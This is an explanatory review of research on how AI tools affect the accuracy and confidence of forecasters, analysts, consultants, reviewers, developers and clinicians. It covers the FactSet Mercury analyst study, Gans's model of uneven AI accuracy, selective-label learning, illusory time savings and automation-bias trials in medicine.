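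Stock returns are unusually hard to predict, and managers more often need to know what will happen if they change something. For example, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs and give the work to an AI voice bot. Its staff union soon reported that call volumes were rising, and the bank reversed the decision the next month. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) uses this case to introduce a test of whether AI models can predict such effects. Ten models forecast the effects of changes such as adding staff or installing a voice agent in simulated bank call centres.

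On average, every model got the direction of each effect right, but all of them exaggerated the size of several. The largest error was in the number of extra repeat calls a voice agent would cause, which the models put at about five times the simulated figure. Extra repeat calls are a drawback of AI, so optimism alone doesn't explain the models' errors. The simulated figure may itself be wrong, though, because the simulator relies on call records from 1999 to 2003 and on assumptions about the effects of AI tools, drawn partly from published research. Siddiqui and Perera also had the models forecast 33 real organisational changes. The models that did best in the simulations tended to do best on these too, apparently in part because they estimated their own uncertainty better.

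### Stock analysts with more information and less accurate forecasts

These tests leave out the people who read a model's output and decide what to do with it. Stock analysts are a good group to study because they publish earnings forecasts under their own names, and the companies later report the actual figures. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happened to their forecasts after a generative AI tool arrived.

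On 14 December 2023, the financial data company FactSet launched Mercury, an assistant that uses FactSet's databases to answer questions in ordinary language and produce charts and presentations. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost. Xue and colleagues collected American analysts' reports from January 2022 to October 2024. Their main sample has 46,853 report-firm pairs (one report's coverage of one company) from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokerages.

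The study compares how reports that cite FactSet as a source changed after the launch with how other reports changed. The other reports indicate what would have happened without Mercury, provided both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. To make that assumption more plausible, Xue and colleagues adjusted for the date of the report, lasting differences between analysts, and anything affecting a particular company or brokerage in a particular year.

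After the launch, FactSet reports became richer, but their forecasts became less accurate. Relative to other reports, they drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis. They were also about 3 percentage points more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

An analyst's accuracy here is the median error of all analysts who had forecast the same company's earnings in the previous 90 days, minus the analyst's own error, divided by the standard deviation of those analysts' errors. Accuracy fell by 0.157, which is about 1.6 cents a share of extra error if the standard deviation is 10 cents. The average forecast in the sample beat the median by 0.435 on this scale, since a newer forecast can use newer information. The fall was roughly a third of that advantage.

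Xue and colleagues argue that the tool gave analysts more material than they had time to check and combine. The fall was larger among those with heavier workloads:

| Analysts' workload | Change in relative accuracy under heavier load | Under lighter load |
|---|---|---|
| Many or few companies to follow | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Small or large team | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Forecasts for several companies that day, or for one | −0.205 | −0.066 |

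None of the changes under lighter load is distinguishable from zero. But the differences between heavier and lighter load are less certain than they appear in the table. Only the first is significant at the 5% level, even with a lenient one-sided test.

The researchers also checked whether the information itself had got worse. They trained a standard machine-learning model to predict earnings from signals in the reports, the companies' finances and other analysts' recent forecasts. Using 100 different random splits of the data, they trained the model on 70% and tested it on the rest. The model was slightly more accurate than the analysts overall. Its accuracy did not fall for FactSet reports after the launch (a change of +0.018, indistinguishable from zero), while the analysts' accuracy in the same tests fell by 0.100.

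This supports the idea that analysts struggled to process good information, but it doesn't prove it. The machine could have ignored whatever Mercury added and relied on the finances and the other analysts' forecasts. A separate test partly answers this objection. The positive and negative signals in FactSet reports predicted later changes in earnings just as well after the launch as before it. But the signals conflicted with each other more after the launch, and reports with more conflicting signals had less accurate forecasts.

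### How strong the analyst evidence is

The main weakness is that Xue and colleagues could not see who used Mercury. They treated a citation of FactSet after the launch as a sign of exposure to its AI, but an analyst can take a figure from FactSet without using Mercury. By the end of its 2024 financial year, FactSet had over 50 clients in the preview programme for its AI products, but it is unclear how many of the sampled brokerages used them. Software that detects AI-written text flagged FactSet reports more often after the launch, but the evidence for this was only marginal.

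Analysts also chose whether to cite FactSet, and the share of reports that did so rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Some of the fall in accuracy could therefore reflect a change in who was citing it, or in which reports. Xue and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways to deal with this:

| Comparison | Change in relative accuracy | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −0.157 | 1% level |
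| Same analyst covering the same company | −0.097 | 10% level only |
| Analysts who consistently cited FactSet and those who never did | −0.100 | 5% level |
| Brokerages that consistently cited FactSet and those that never did | −0.074 | 10% level only |
| Adjusting for each company, analyst and brokerage month by month | −0.184 | 1% level |

Every version shows a fall, but the largest is more than twice the smallest. One of the weaker results comes from comparing the same analyst's forecasts for the same company, a particularly useful comparison because it removes any lasting advantage that some analysts have with some companies. The timing does fit, however. In each quarter of 2023 the difference between the two sets of reports was close to its 2022 level, and a clear fall appeared from the second quarter of 2024. Reports citing rival data companies showed no such change.

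Some analysts in the comparison group probably used ChatGPT or other AI tools. Xue and colleagues say this should make their estimate too small, since it blurs the difference between the groups. That is right if all AI tools affect accuracy in the same direction. But the researchers also cite a study of Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT that suggests general chatbots make analysts more accurate. If chatbots were improving the comparison group's forecasts, FactSet reports would look worse even if Mercury did no harm.

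The study measures accuracy, not stated confidence. Analysts publish a single earnings figure without a range, so their forecasts don't show whether the extra sources made them more confident or whether conflicting evidence made them more hesitant. In a survey of professional analysts cited by Xue and colleagues, 9% said that AI improved their forecasts and 55% had concerns about its accuracy or bias, which suggests that many were wary of these tools. Investors don't seem to have treated the richer reports as more valuable. FactSet reports led to about 21% less unusual trading after the launch, though this result disappeared in the month-by-month comparison.

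### An early warning from consultants

A 2023 experiment found that skilled professionals can also do worse with AI by following its wrong answers. Harvard D3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts how researchers gave 758 Boston Consulting Group staff realistic assignments, with or without GPT-4. On a task about inventing and marketing a product, staff with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% better.

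Another task asked for advice on brand strategy, and the right answer depended on both a spreadsheet and clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the clues. Consultants were right 84.5% of the time without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and only 60% with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The researchers called this uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses a "jagged frontier".

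The study appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, but it tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Today's models may well solve that brand case, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about current tools. The figures also measure correctness, not how sure the consultants were. People using current tools may still face the consultants' problem, which was that the two assignments gave no obvious sign of which one GPT-4 would get wrong. Someone who had just watched it do well on the first task would have had reason to trust it on the second.

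### Evidence that AI improves forecasts

Other studies of analysts have found that AI helps. *AI-powered Analysts* reports that analysts at brokerages with more AI make more accurate earnings forecasts. It also finds that AI makes them less optimistic and reduces how much accuracy they lose when tired. The finding on tiredness is hard to reconcile with Xue and colleagues' finding that the harm was greatest on busy days.

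The two studies may be looking at different uses of AI. A tool that summarises documents reduces the demands on an analyst's attention, whereas one that finds more charts and sources adds to them. Brokerages that invest heavily in AI may also have more time and staff to learn to use it well. But they may just employ better analysts, in which case an advantage they already had would be mistaken for an effect of AI.

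*Has Earnings Forecast Accuracy Improved in the AI Era?* (2026) found that analysts' forecasts for both large and small American companies became substantially more accurate from 2023. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, because the study compares periods rather than users and non-users of AI. Accuracy had fallen during the pandemic, especially for small companies, and would probably have recovered as business returned to normal.

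### Have firms become better or worse calibrated?

The studies of executives and analysts cover individuals or small teams. A more direct test would compare how often outcomes fell within a firm's own forecast ranges before and after the firm adopted an AI tool. We found no study that does this.

The closest study is *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Accounting and Management Earnings Forecast*. Li, Ma and colleagues looked at the earnings forecasts that companies' managers publish, and used job advertisements to identify companies that had begun hiring accountants with AI skills. After adoption, those companies' forecasts became more accurate relative to other companies'. AI seemed to help by getting new information into forecasts sooner and by reducing errors caused by economic uncertainty. It did not seem to reduce deliberate bias by managers who had a financial reason to skew their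 forecasts.

This is encouraging evidence about accuracy in real companies, although hiring skilled accountants might improve forecasts even if they never used AI. It doesn't show whether the companies became better calibrated, because that also depends on how wide they made their ranges. Suppose a company's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 cents a share, and it publishes a range of 12 cents either side of its best guess. If the errors follow a bell curve, earnings will land in the range about 77% of the time. With AI, the standard deviation falls to 8 cents, and the managers become so confident that they halve the range to 6 cents either side. The company's forecasts are now more accurate, but earnings will land in the range only about 55% of the time.

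Researchers can check company forecasts for overconfidence using public data, because many listed companies publish both their forecast ranges and their results. Call and colleagues compared the two for companies in general, but did not separate companies by whether they use AI.

For smaller businesses, the best baseline comes from Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025). *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* uses sales forecasts collected over five years from more than 6,000 American firms, which had a financial incentive to be accurate. The forecasts were biased and overprecise, and they contained errors that the firms could have predicted, with smaller firms doing worst. A small firm that starts using AI for its sales forecasts was therefore probably overconfident already, and an AI model with slightly narrow ranges could still improve on the firm's own guesses.

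## Why might an organisation trust a tool more than its record justifies?

The forecasting studies measured changes in accuracy, but they provide little evidence about how an organisation forms its opinion of a tool. That opinion can become too favourable even when all the staff are careful. The organisation may rely on an average that doesn't fit its own work, count the same opinion twice, never learn how some cases would have turned out if it had decided differently, or believe users who misjudge how much the tool helps.

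### Averages can hide weak spots

Buyers often judge a tool by its average score on a test. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why users may encounter more errors than that average suggests. He introduces the model with a bridge whose supports stand alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The supports represent tasks whose answers the AI knows, and the planks between them represent its guesses about other tasks. Long planks sag more than short ones.

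Suppose a bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge covers four fifths of the distance on 8-metre spans, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they accept a weighted average of at most 6 metres, they would wrongly decide to cross if they relied on the engineer's figure.

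In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the right answer varies unpredictably from one task to the next (it follows a Brownian motion, a kind of random walk). The AI knows the answers at scattered points and fills in the rest by drawing straight lines between them. At a distance d into a gap of length X, its expected squared error is d(X − d)/X, which is zero at either end and largest in the middle. Averaged over the whole gap, the error is X/6, so it grows with the length of the gap. The average gap that users meet is:

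average gap × (1 + CV²)

Here CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. For the bridge, the CV is 3/5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. If the known points lie at random, the CV is 1, and users' expected error is twice what they would infer from a test that weights every gap equally.

A more capable AI reduces errors, but this discrepancy remains. With twice as many supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the average span underfoot falls to 3.4 metres, which is still 36% more than the engineer's average. Tests can also give suppliers poor incentives. Adding a support in the middle of an 8-metre span reduces users' error 16 times as much as adding one in the middle of a 2-metre span, but both improve the score equally if the test weights every span the same.

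The same arithmetic applies to ordinary office work. A supplier might test a claims tool on equal numbers of ten types of insurance claim and find that it is right on 95% of claims in eight of the types and 60% in the other two, an average of 88%. If half of an insurer's claims belonged to the two difficult types, the tool would be right on only 77.5% of the insurer's claims overall. Managers who relied on the supplier's average would expect 120 errors in 1,000 claims but get 225.

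The discrepancy disappears if the test uses a random sample of the organisation's own cases, and reverses if the test has a higher proportion of hard cases than the organisation sees. Gans's result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large the discrepancy is for real products, or even its usual direction.

There is better evidence that current models are uneven in ways users would struggle to predict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their estimated chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row, averaged 86%.

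Small differences in single-try accuracy became large when the researchers required consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries but by 29.4 on the stricter measure. A buyer comparing only the usual single-try scores might think the two models almost interchangeable.

A model's score will inevitably fall somewhat when it has to be right 16 times. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would pass only 61% of the groups. The best models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any error had errors on only one of the four variants, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. An organisation that tried only those three, six times each, would see 18 right answers and have no warning about the fourth.

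People can't safely use how hard they find a question to predict whether a model will get it right. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to get right the kinds of question people most often got wrong (a correlation of −0.64). Most of the models' wrong answers came without a warning. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 7% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and Anthropic's on 39%.

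These figures don't estimate how often the models fail at ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People answered about 91% of the original questions correctly. The study measured accuracy and consistency, not how much anyone trusted the models.

An organisation can check whether an average has misled it by recording the tool's accuracy separately for each type of case and comparing the total number of errors with what managers expected. The insurer would find its 105 extra errors concentrated in two types of claim, and would also learn where to stop using the tool.

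A tool's uneven performance can also cause too little trust. People who can't tell which tasks it does well have to accept or reject it for all of them, and if they reject it, they lose its help where it is reliable. In Gans's model, people who have learned to avoid a tool for some tasks may also fail to notice when a newer version gets better at them. Abandoning a tool after its first visible mistake is cruder still. A tool that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten cases, so staff who follow this rule would usually reject it, even if they are right only 80% of the time themselves.

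### One opinion can count as two

Many organisations have a person review a tool's recommendations and treat the reviewer's agreement as a reason to be more confident. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the reviewer reached the answer independently.

If a reviewer is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, a tool is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 2% (0.2 × 0.1). They therefore agree on 74% of cases and are right on 97.3% of those (0.72 ÷ 0.74). If the reviewer copies the tool instead, they agree on every case and are right on 90%. A manager who wrongly assumes that they work independently would then expect 2.7% of the agreed decisions to be wrong, when 10% are.

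Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between, copying some answers and working out others. For 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| Share of cases in which the reviewer copies | Cases on which they agree | Agreed decisions that are right | Tool's 100 errors that the reviewer disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 97.3% | 80 |
| Half | 870 | 93.1% | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 90.0% | 0 |

As staff copy the tool's recommendations more often, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that the tool is right, and more of its errors go unchallenged. A manager who sees more agreement and fewer disputes could easily take them as a sign that the tool is improving.

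This can happen even if the reviewer isn't lazy. Copying raises her accuracy from 80% to 90%, so it may be the sensible choice if her employer judges her on the share of cases she gets right.

Even when a person and a tool don't copy each other, their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems if they rely on the same clues, as they probably did in the income experiment by Li and colleagues. Experts can overlook this too, as when radiologists neglect how much of their information a tool also uses.

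Using a second AI model as the reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this. Kelly and colleagues found that different companies' models often failed on the same question. In one group of four question variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together drew only 11. Models that fail the same question may give different wrong answers, and the disagreement would alert a user, but on a yes-or-no decision they would all give the same wrong answer.

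An organisation can test for this by having reviewers answer a random sample of cases before they see the tool's recommendation. In the example, agreement well above 74% at that stage would suggest that the reviewer and the tool tend to make the same mistakes. If agreement rises once reviewers have seen the recommendation, they are probably copying the tool in some cases. To show that managers are overconfident, the organisation would also need to know what error rate managers expected among decisions where the reviewer and the tool agreed.

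Managers or reviewers can also trust the tool too little, if they treat every disagreement as evidence that it has failed. When the independent reviewer and the tool disagree, the tool is right 69% of the time. A reviewer who always keeps her own answer would be right in 80% of all cases, the same as without the tool.

### Some outcomes never come to light

A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in hiring and college admissions, where decision-makers learn results only for the people they accept. Researchers call such incomplete records "selective labels". A related problem in medicine is "verification bias", which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses in connection with heart disease. Doctors who give a definitive test only to some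 patients can't be sure how many of the others they misdiagnosed.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay. Its tool approves 500, and 450 of them repay, so the tool appears from the lender's records to be right 90% of the time. But 350 of the 500 people it refused would also have repaid. The tool was right about 450 of the people it approved and 150 of those it refused, or 60% of all applicants. The lender cannot find the 350 mistaken refusals in its repayment records, because those records cover only the people it lent to.

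*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on real credit models which found that tests on approved applicants gave systematically misleading estimates of the models' accuracy for everyone who applied. Lenders' existing records can also go out of date. Models that predict loan defaults have failed after lenders changed their behaviour.

Missing outcomes affect how people learn about a tool. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models someone who supervises a machine. In each case, she forms her own view, receives the machine's recommendation and decides whether to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. She learns the truth only if she acts.

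The machine is either better or worse than she is, but she doesn't know which. After each confirmed result she updates her belief about it using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If she doesn't act, her belief stays the same. The more she believes in the machine, the more willing she is to let it overrule her, which in turn affects which outcomes she sees. De Véricourt and Gurkan proved what eventually happens to her belief:

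| | Few cases need action | Many cases need action |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is better | She wavers forever | She learns that it is better |
| The machine is worse | She learns that it is worse | She becomes certain, but possibly of the wrong answer |

The exact line between "few" and "many" differs between the two machines. Both failures happen because, once she follows the machine, she checks only the cases it flags. If most cases need action, most of the flags turn out to be right even when the machine is poor, and she never sees the cases it missed. If few need action, even a good machine can raise enough false alarms to lose her trust. She then goes back to her own judgement, sees results that favour the machine, and starts to trust it again.

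The mathematics comes down to whether an average case raises or lowers her belief. While she follows the machine, the average change in her belief, measured as the logarithm of the odds that the machine is better, is:

p × a × ln(a₁/a₂) + (1 − p) × f × ln(f₁/f₂)

Here p is the share of cases that need action, a is the share of those cases that the machine flags, and f is the share of the other cases that it wrongly flags. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the rates of a better and a worse machine.

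Suppose a better machine flags 90% of the cases that need action and 10% of those that don't, while a worse machine flags 70% and 20%. If half of all cases need action and she has the worse machine, the formula gives 0.088 − 0.069 = +0.019, so the average case makes her slightly more confident in a machine she shouldn't trust. With these rates, her confidence in the worse machine grows whenever more than about 44% of cases need action. If she has the better machine, following it reduces her trust whenever fewer than about 23% of cases need action.

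Chance also matters when she has the worse machine. After an early run of false alarms, she may return to her own judgement. She would then discover some of the cases the machine missed and learn that it is worse. If the early flags happen to be right, she may keep relying on the machine and never learn this.

This analysis involved no real doctors or firms, so it shows that such errors are possible, not that they are common. It does suggest that lasting over-trust is more likely among lenders than in screening clinics. Most loan applicants would repay, so a lender that acts on a tool's approvals will usually see good results even if the tool is mediocre. In a screening clinic, few patients have the disease, and doubts about a good tool may never go away.

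A lack of feedback may also help explain algorithm aversion, the tendency to override software that is better than one's own judgement. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a summary of the research by the business school ESMT Berlin, points out that people may override a good machine without being prejudiced against it, because they have never received feedback showing how good it is.

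To find out whether missing outcomes have distorted its view of a tool, an organisation needs results for some of the cases the tool would reject. A lender could approve a small random share of these applicants, or it could compare its loan officers. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes an established method that uses differences between decision-makers. If strict and lenient officers receive similar applicants, the extra loans approved by lenient officers show how some of the strict officers' refusals would have turned out. De Véricourt and Gurkan's proofs support another approach, in which staff act on their own judgement while the organisation quietly logs the machine's recommendations. In their model, the supervisor then always learns the truth eventually.

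### Users misjudge how much time they save

When outcomes are hard to measure, managers may simply ask staff whether a tool helps. The answers can be sincere and still far too favourable. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people on simple tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or editing text. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot, and other people then did them:

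| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their speed without AI well, but expected to be twice as fast with AI as they were. The actual saving was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier versions of the tasks AI made people 10 seconds slower. Just writing the prompt took an average of 49 seconds. In an office that does 10,000 such tasks a month, a manager who believed these predictions would expect to save 155 hours but would actually save 21.

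Using the tool didn't correct the error. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI on later tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were more likely to think it was faster. A firm that waits until its staff have used a tool before asking their opinion of it may therefore get an even less accurate answer.

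People may confuse saving effort with saving time. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI reduced the effort people reported by 0.61 points on a 7-point scale but didn't make them significantly faster overall. The largest misjudgement they describe was on a logic problem, where people expected AI to save them more than two minutes but took almost two minutes longer with it, apparently because the chatbot's answers were long and hard to follow. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and all the tasks were short, so the results may not apply to the long assignments that people now give to AI agents.

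In early 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced software developers list a total of 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by an average of 40 percentage points, so they believed it had saved them about a fifth of their time.

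The slowdown is no longer good evidence of how AI affects developers. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. With AI, developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial tended to leave out the people and tasks with the most to gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason.

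Because trials have become harder to run, researchers have turned to other measures, each with its own bias. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI, but estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. The gap may arise because people use AI to quickly do extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed especially large gains in value. It could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

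Computer records avoid only some of these problems. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from its own staff's sessions with a coding agent, but warned that the result was probably too high because the records left out everything people did without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be.

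These studies all concern time or output, so they don't measure whether people are too sure that their decisions are right. They matter for organisational overconfidence because a firm that believes in savings that don't exist may cut staff, promise earlier deadlines or drop a check. A firm would have to time comparable tasks with and without the tool, preferably in random order, and ask the same people to estimate the difference to tell whether its staff's reports are misleading.

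People who know about this bias can overcorrect for it. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group in its survey. METR is inclined to think that its earlier findings had made its staff more realistic, but accepts that they may be giving those findings too much weight. A firm would be overcorrecting if it rejected today's coding tools because of the 2025 slowdown, or if it dismissed everything its staff said about a tool instead of timing their work.

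## What has happened in hospitals and clinics?

Doctors can follow an AI's mistakes even after training in how to spot them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half had access to the original suggestions, while the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases.

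Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given sound suggestions and 73.3% in the group whose suggestions contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

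These averages understate the harm from a wrong suggestion, because half of the suggestions in the second group were sound. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so scores probably fell further among those who did.

Both groups in the trial had ChatGPT, one with good advice and the other with bad, so the results don't show whether the physicians would have done better without it. Suppose they would have scored 75% unaided, 85% with good advice and 57% with bad advice. A tool that was wrong in 10% of cases would then raise their average score to 82%, and it would have to be wrong in more than about 36% of cases to bring the average below 75%. The trial is good evidence that an AI tool's mistakes can mislead trained doctors, but the tool's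 overall effect also depends on how often it makes them. The trial shows over-reliance, but it doesn't show whether the physicians were too sure of themselves, because the researchers scored their diagnoses and didn't measure their confidence.

An older experiment suggests that experience only partly protects against wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They also showed the radiologists a grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI. When this grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right on about 20% of images, the moderately experienced on 25% and the most experienced on 45%.

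This experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it provides little evidence about the net effect of using AI. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That caution is fair about the size of the effect, but its direction was the same in both experiments and in the older one by Lyell and colleagues, in which false alerts misled medical students prescribing drugs.

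### Clinicians who became surer

Two studies from June 2026 also asked clinicians how confident they were. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that reads a child's medical notes, underlines behaviours that match the official criteria for autism, and suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians reviewed four real cases, two of them with the tool. For each case, they decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation and rated their confidence, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident).

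With the tool, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was incorrect. Only ten decisions involved an incorrect suggestion, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The results differed more by training:

| | Trainees: right decisions | Trainees: average confidence | Fully trained: right decisions | Fully trained: average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
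| No tool | 13 of 20 | 0.70 | 15 of 22 | 1.45 |
| Correct suggestion | 11 of 16 | 1.12 | 9 of 16 | 1.50 |
| Incorrect suggestion | 0 of 4 | 1.25 | 4 of 6 | 1.50 |

Average confidence was 1.33 with the tool and 1.09 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Nearly all of the increase came from trainees. Overall accuracy did not rise. Clinicians were right in 57.1% of cases with the tool and 66.7% without it, though this difference could also be due to chance. They were about as confident after an incorrect suggestion as after a correct one, so a supervisor could not have used their confidence to identify the decisions that needed checking.

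Leroy and colleagues conclude that the tool can help inexperienced clinicians when its suggestions are correct. Their evidence is thin, because trainees who saw a correct suggestion scored 69%, compared with 65% for trainees without the tool. The scoring may also have been harsh, because the researchers judged decisions to refer against an expert's diagnosis, and a careful doctor might reasonably refer a child who turns out not to have autism.

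In one of the two cases with an incorrect suggestion, the researchers had meant to remove any mention of the diagnosis from the notes, but they accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism. The tool suggested that the child did not. Four of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion got the case wrong, compared with three of the six who read the same notes without the tool. These groups are far too small to show that the tool made the difference, but the errors show that clinicians can miss or discount decisive information in a long record, which limits how much protection human review provides.

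Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, collected much more data, but from only ten radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) in Romania. The residents graded mammograms of 223 breasts and rated their confidence in each grade from 1 to 5. At least four weeks later, they reviewed the same images with their earlier answers and the level of suspicion the AI had assigned, and could revise their grade, their confidence or both.

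The residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of the 2,230 readings and their grade in 9.7%. In 14.6% of readings, they changed only their confidence. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, and the share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. The share of grades that exactly matched those of two expert radiologists rose from 46.6% to 47.6%, an increase small enough to be chance.

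When residents changed only their confidence, they said in 83% of cases that they trusted the AI over their initial judgement, and in fewer than 6% that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. The answer about trust is odd, since they had kept their initial grade. They had only three reasons to choose from, and many may have picked this one to mean that the AI agreed with them.

Some extra confidence after agreement is reasonable, as the income-guessing experiment showed. The reasonable amount depends on whether the AI's answer is independent, and here the software analysed some of the same images as the residents. Cîrlig and colleagues did not report whether confidence rose more for correct grades than for incorrect ones. The residents also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 rather than as a probability, so the study can't show whether their calibration improved or worsened.

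The AI did help with the most important decisions. Among breasts that the experts judged suspicious enough to consider a biopsy, the residents gave a similarly high grade to 72.0% on the first reading and 82.3% on the second, without raising more false alarms. Part of their extra confidence may therefore have been justified. But no group of residents took a second look without AI, so some of the increase may have come from the second look itself.

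The residents were easiest to influence when they were unsure. They changed their grade or confidence in 77% of the readings where their initial confidence was lowest, and in only 5% where it was highest. This is sensible if the AI is reliable on difficult images, but if it tends to fail on the images residents find hard, they will be most open to its advice on the images where it is least accurate.

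### Specialists who ignored good advice

Experienced doctors often make the opposite mistake. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 223 dermatologists, recruited mostly through the German professional association, with an average of 15 years' experience. Each judged 24 sets of images of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI's answer on the same scale and could revise their own. The researchers told them that the AI was right about 80% of the time, and deliberately made it wrong on 5 of the 24 sets.

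The dermatologists were right on 63.9% of cases before seeing the AI's answer and 64.9% after. Had they simply copied it, they would have been right on 79%. The cases where only one of them was right show what happened:

| Dermatologist's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |

The AI was right in 71% of these cases. But the dermatologists rarely changed their minds, so they avoided most of its errors and lost most of its benefit. An administrator who saw only how often they rejected bad advice would think oversight was working well.

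The scoring slightly exaggerates the dermatologists' reluctance to follow the AI. Küper and colleagues counted any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 25 to 55 on a malignant lesion was still marked wrong. But on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's answer, so they would have looked reluctant under any scoring rule. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, but those with five years' experience or less gained no more from it than the others did.

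The study measured the dermatologists' accuracy and reliance on the AI, but not how often they thought they were right, so it can't show whether they ignored the AI because they overrated themselves. They may have had good reasons to be wary of an unfamiliar tool, and they were answering a survey, where they couldn't examine a patient and a wrong answer would harm nobody.

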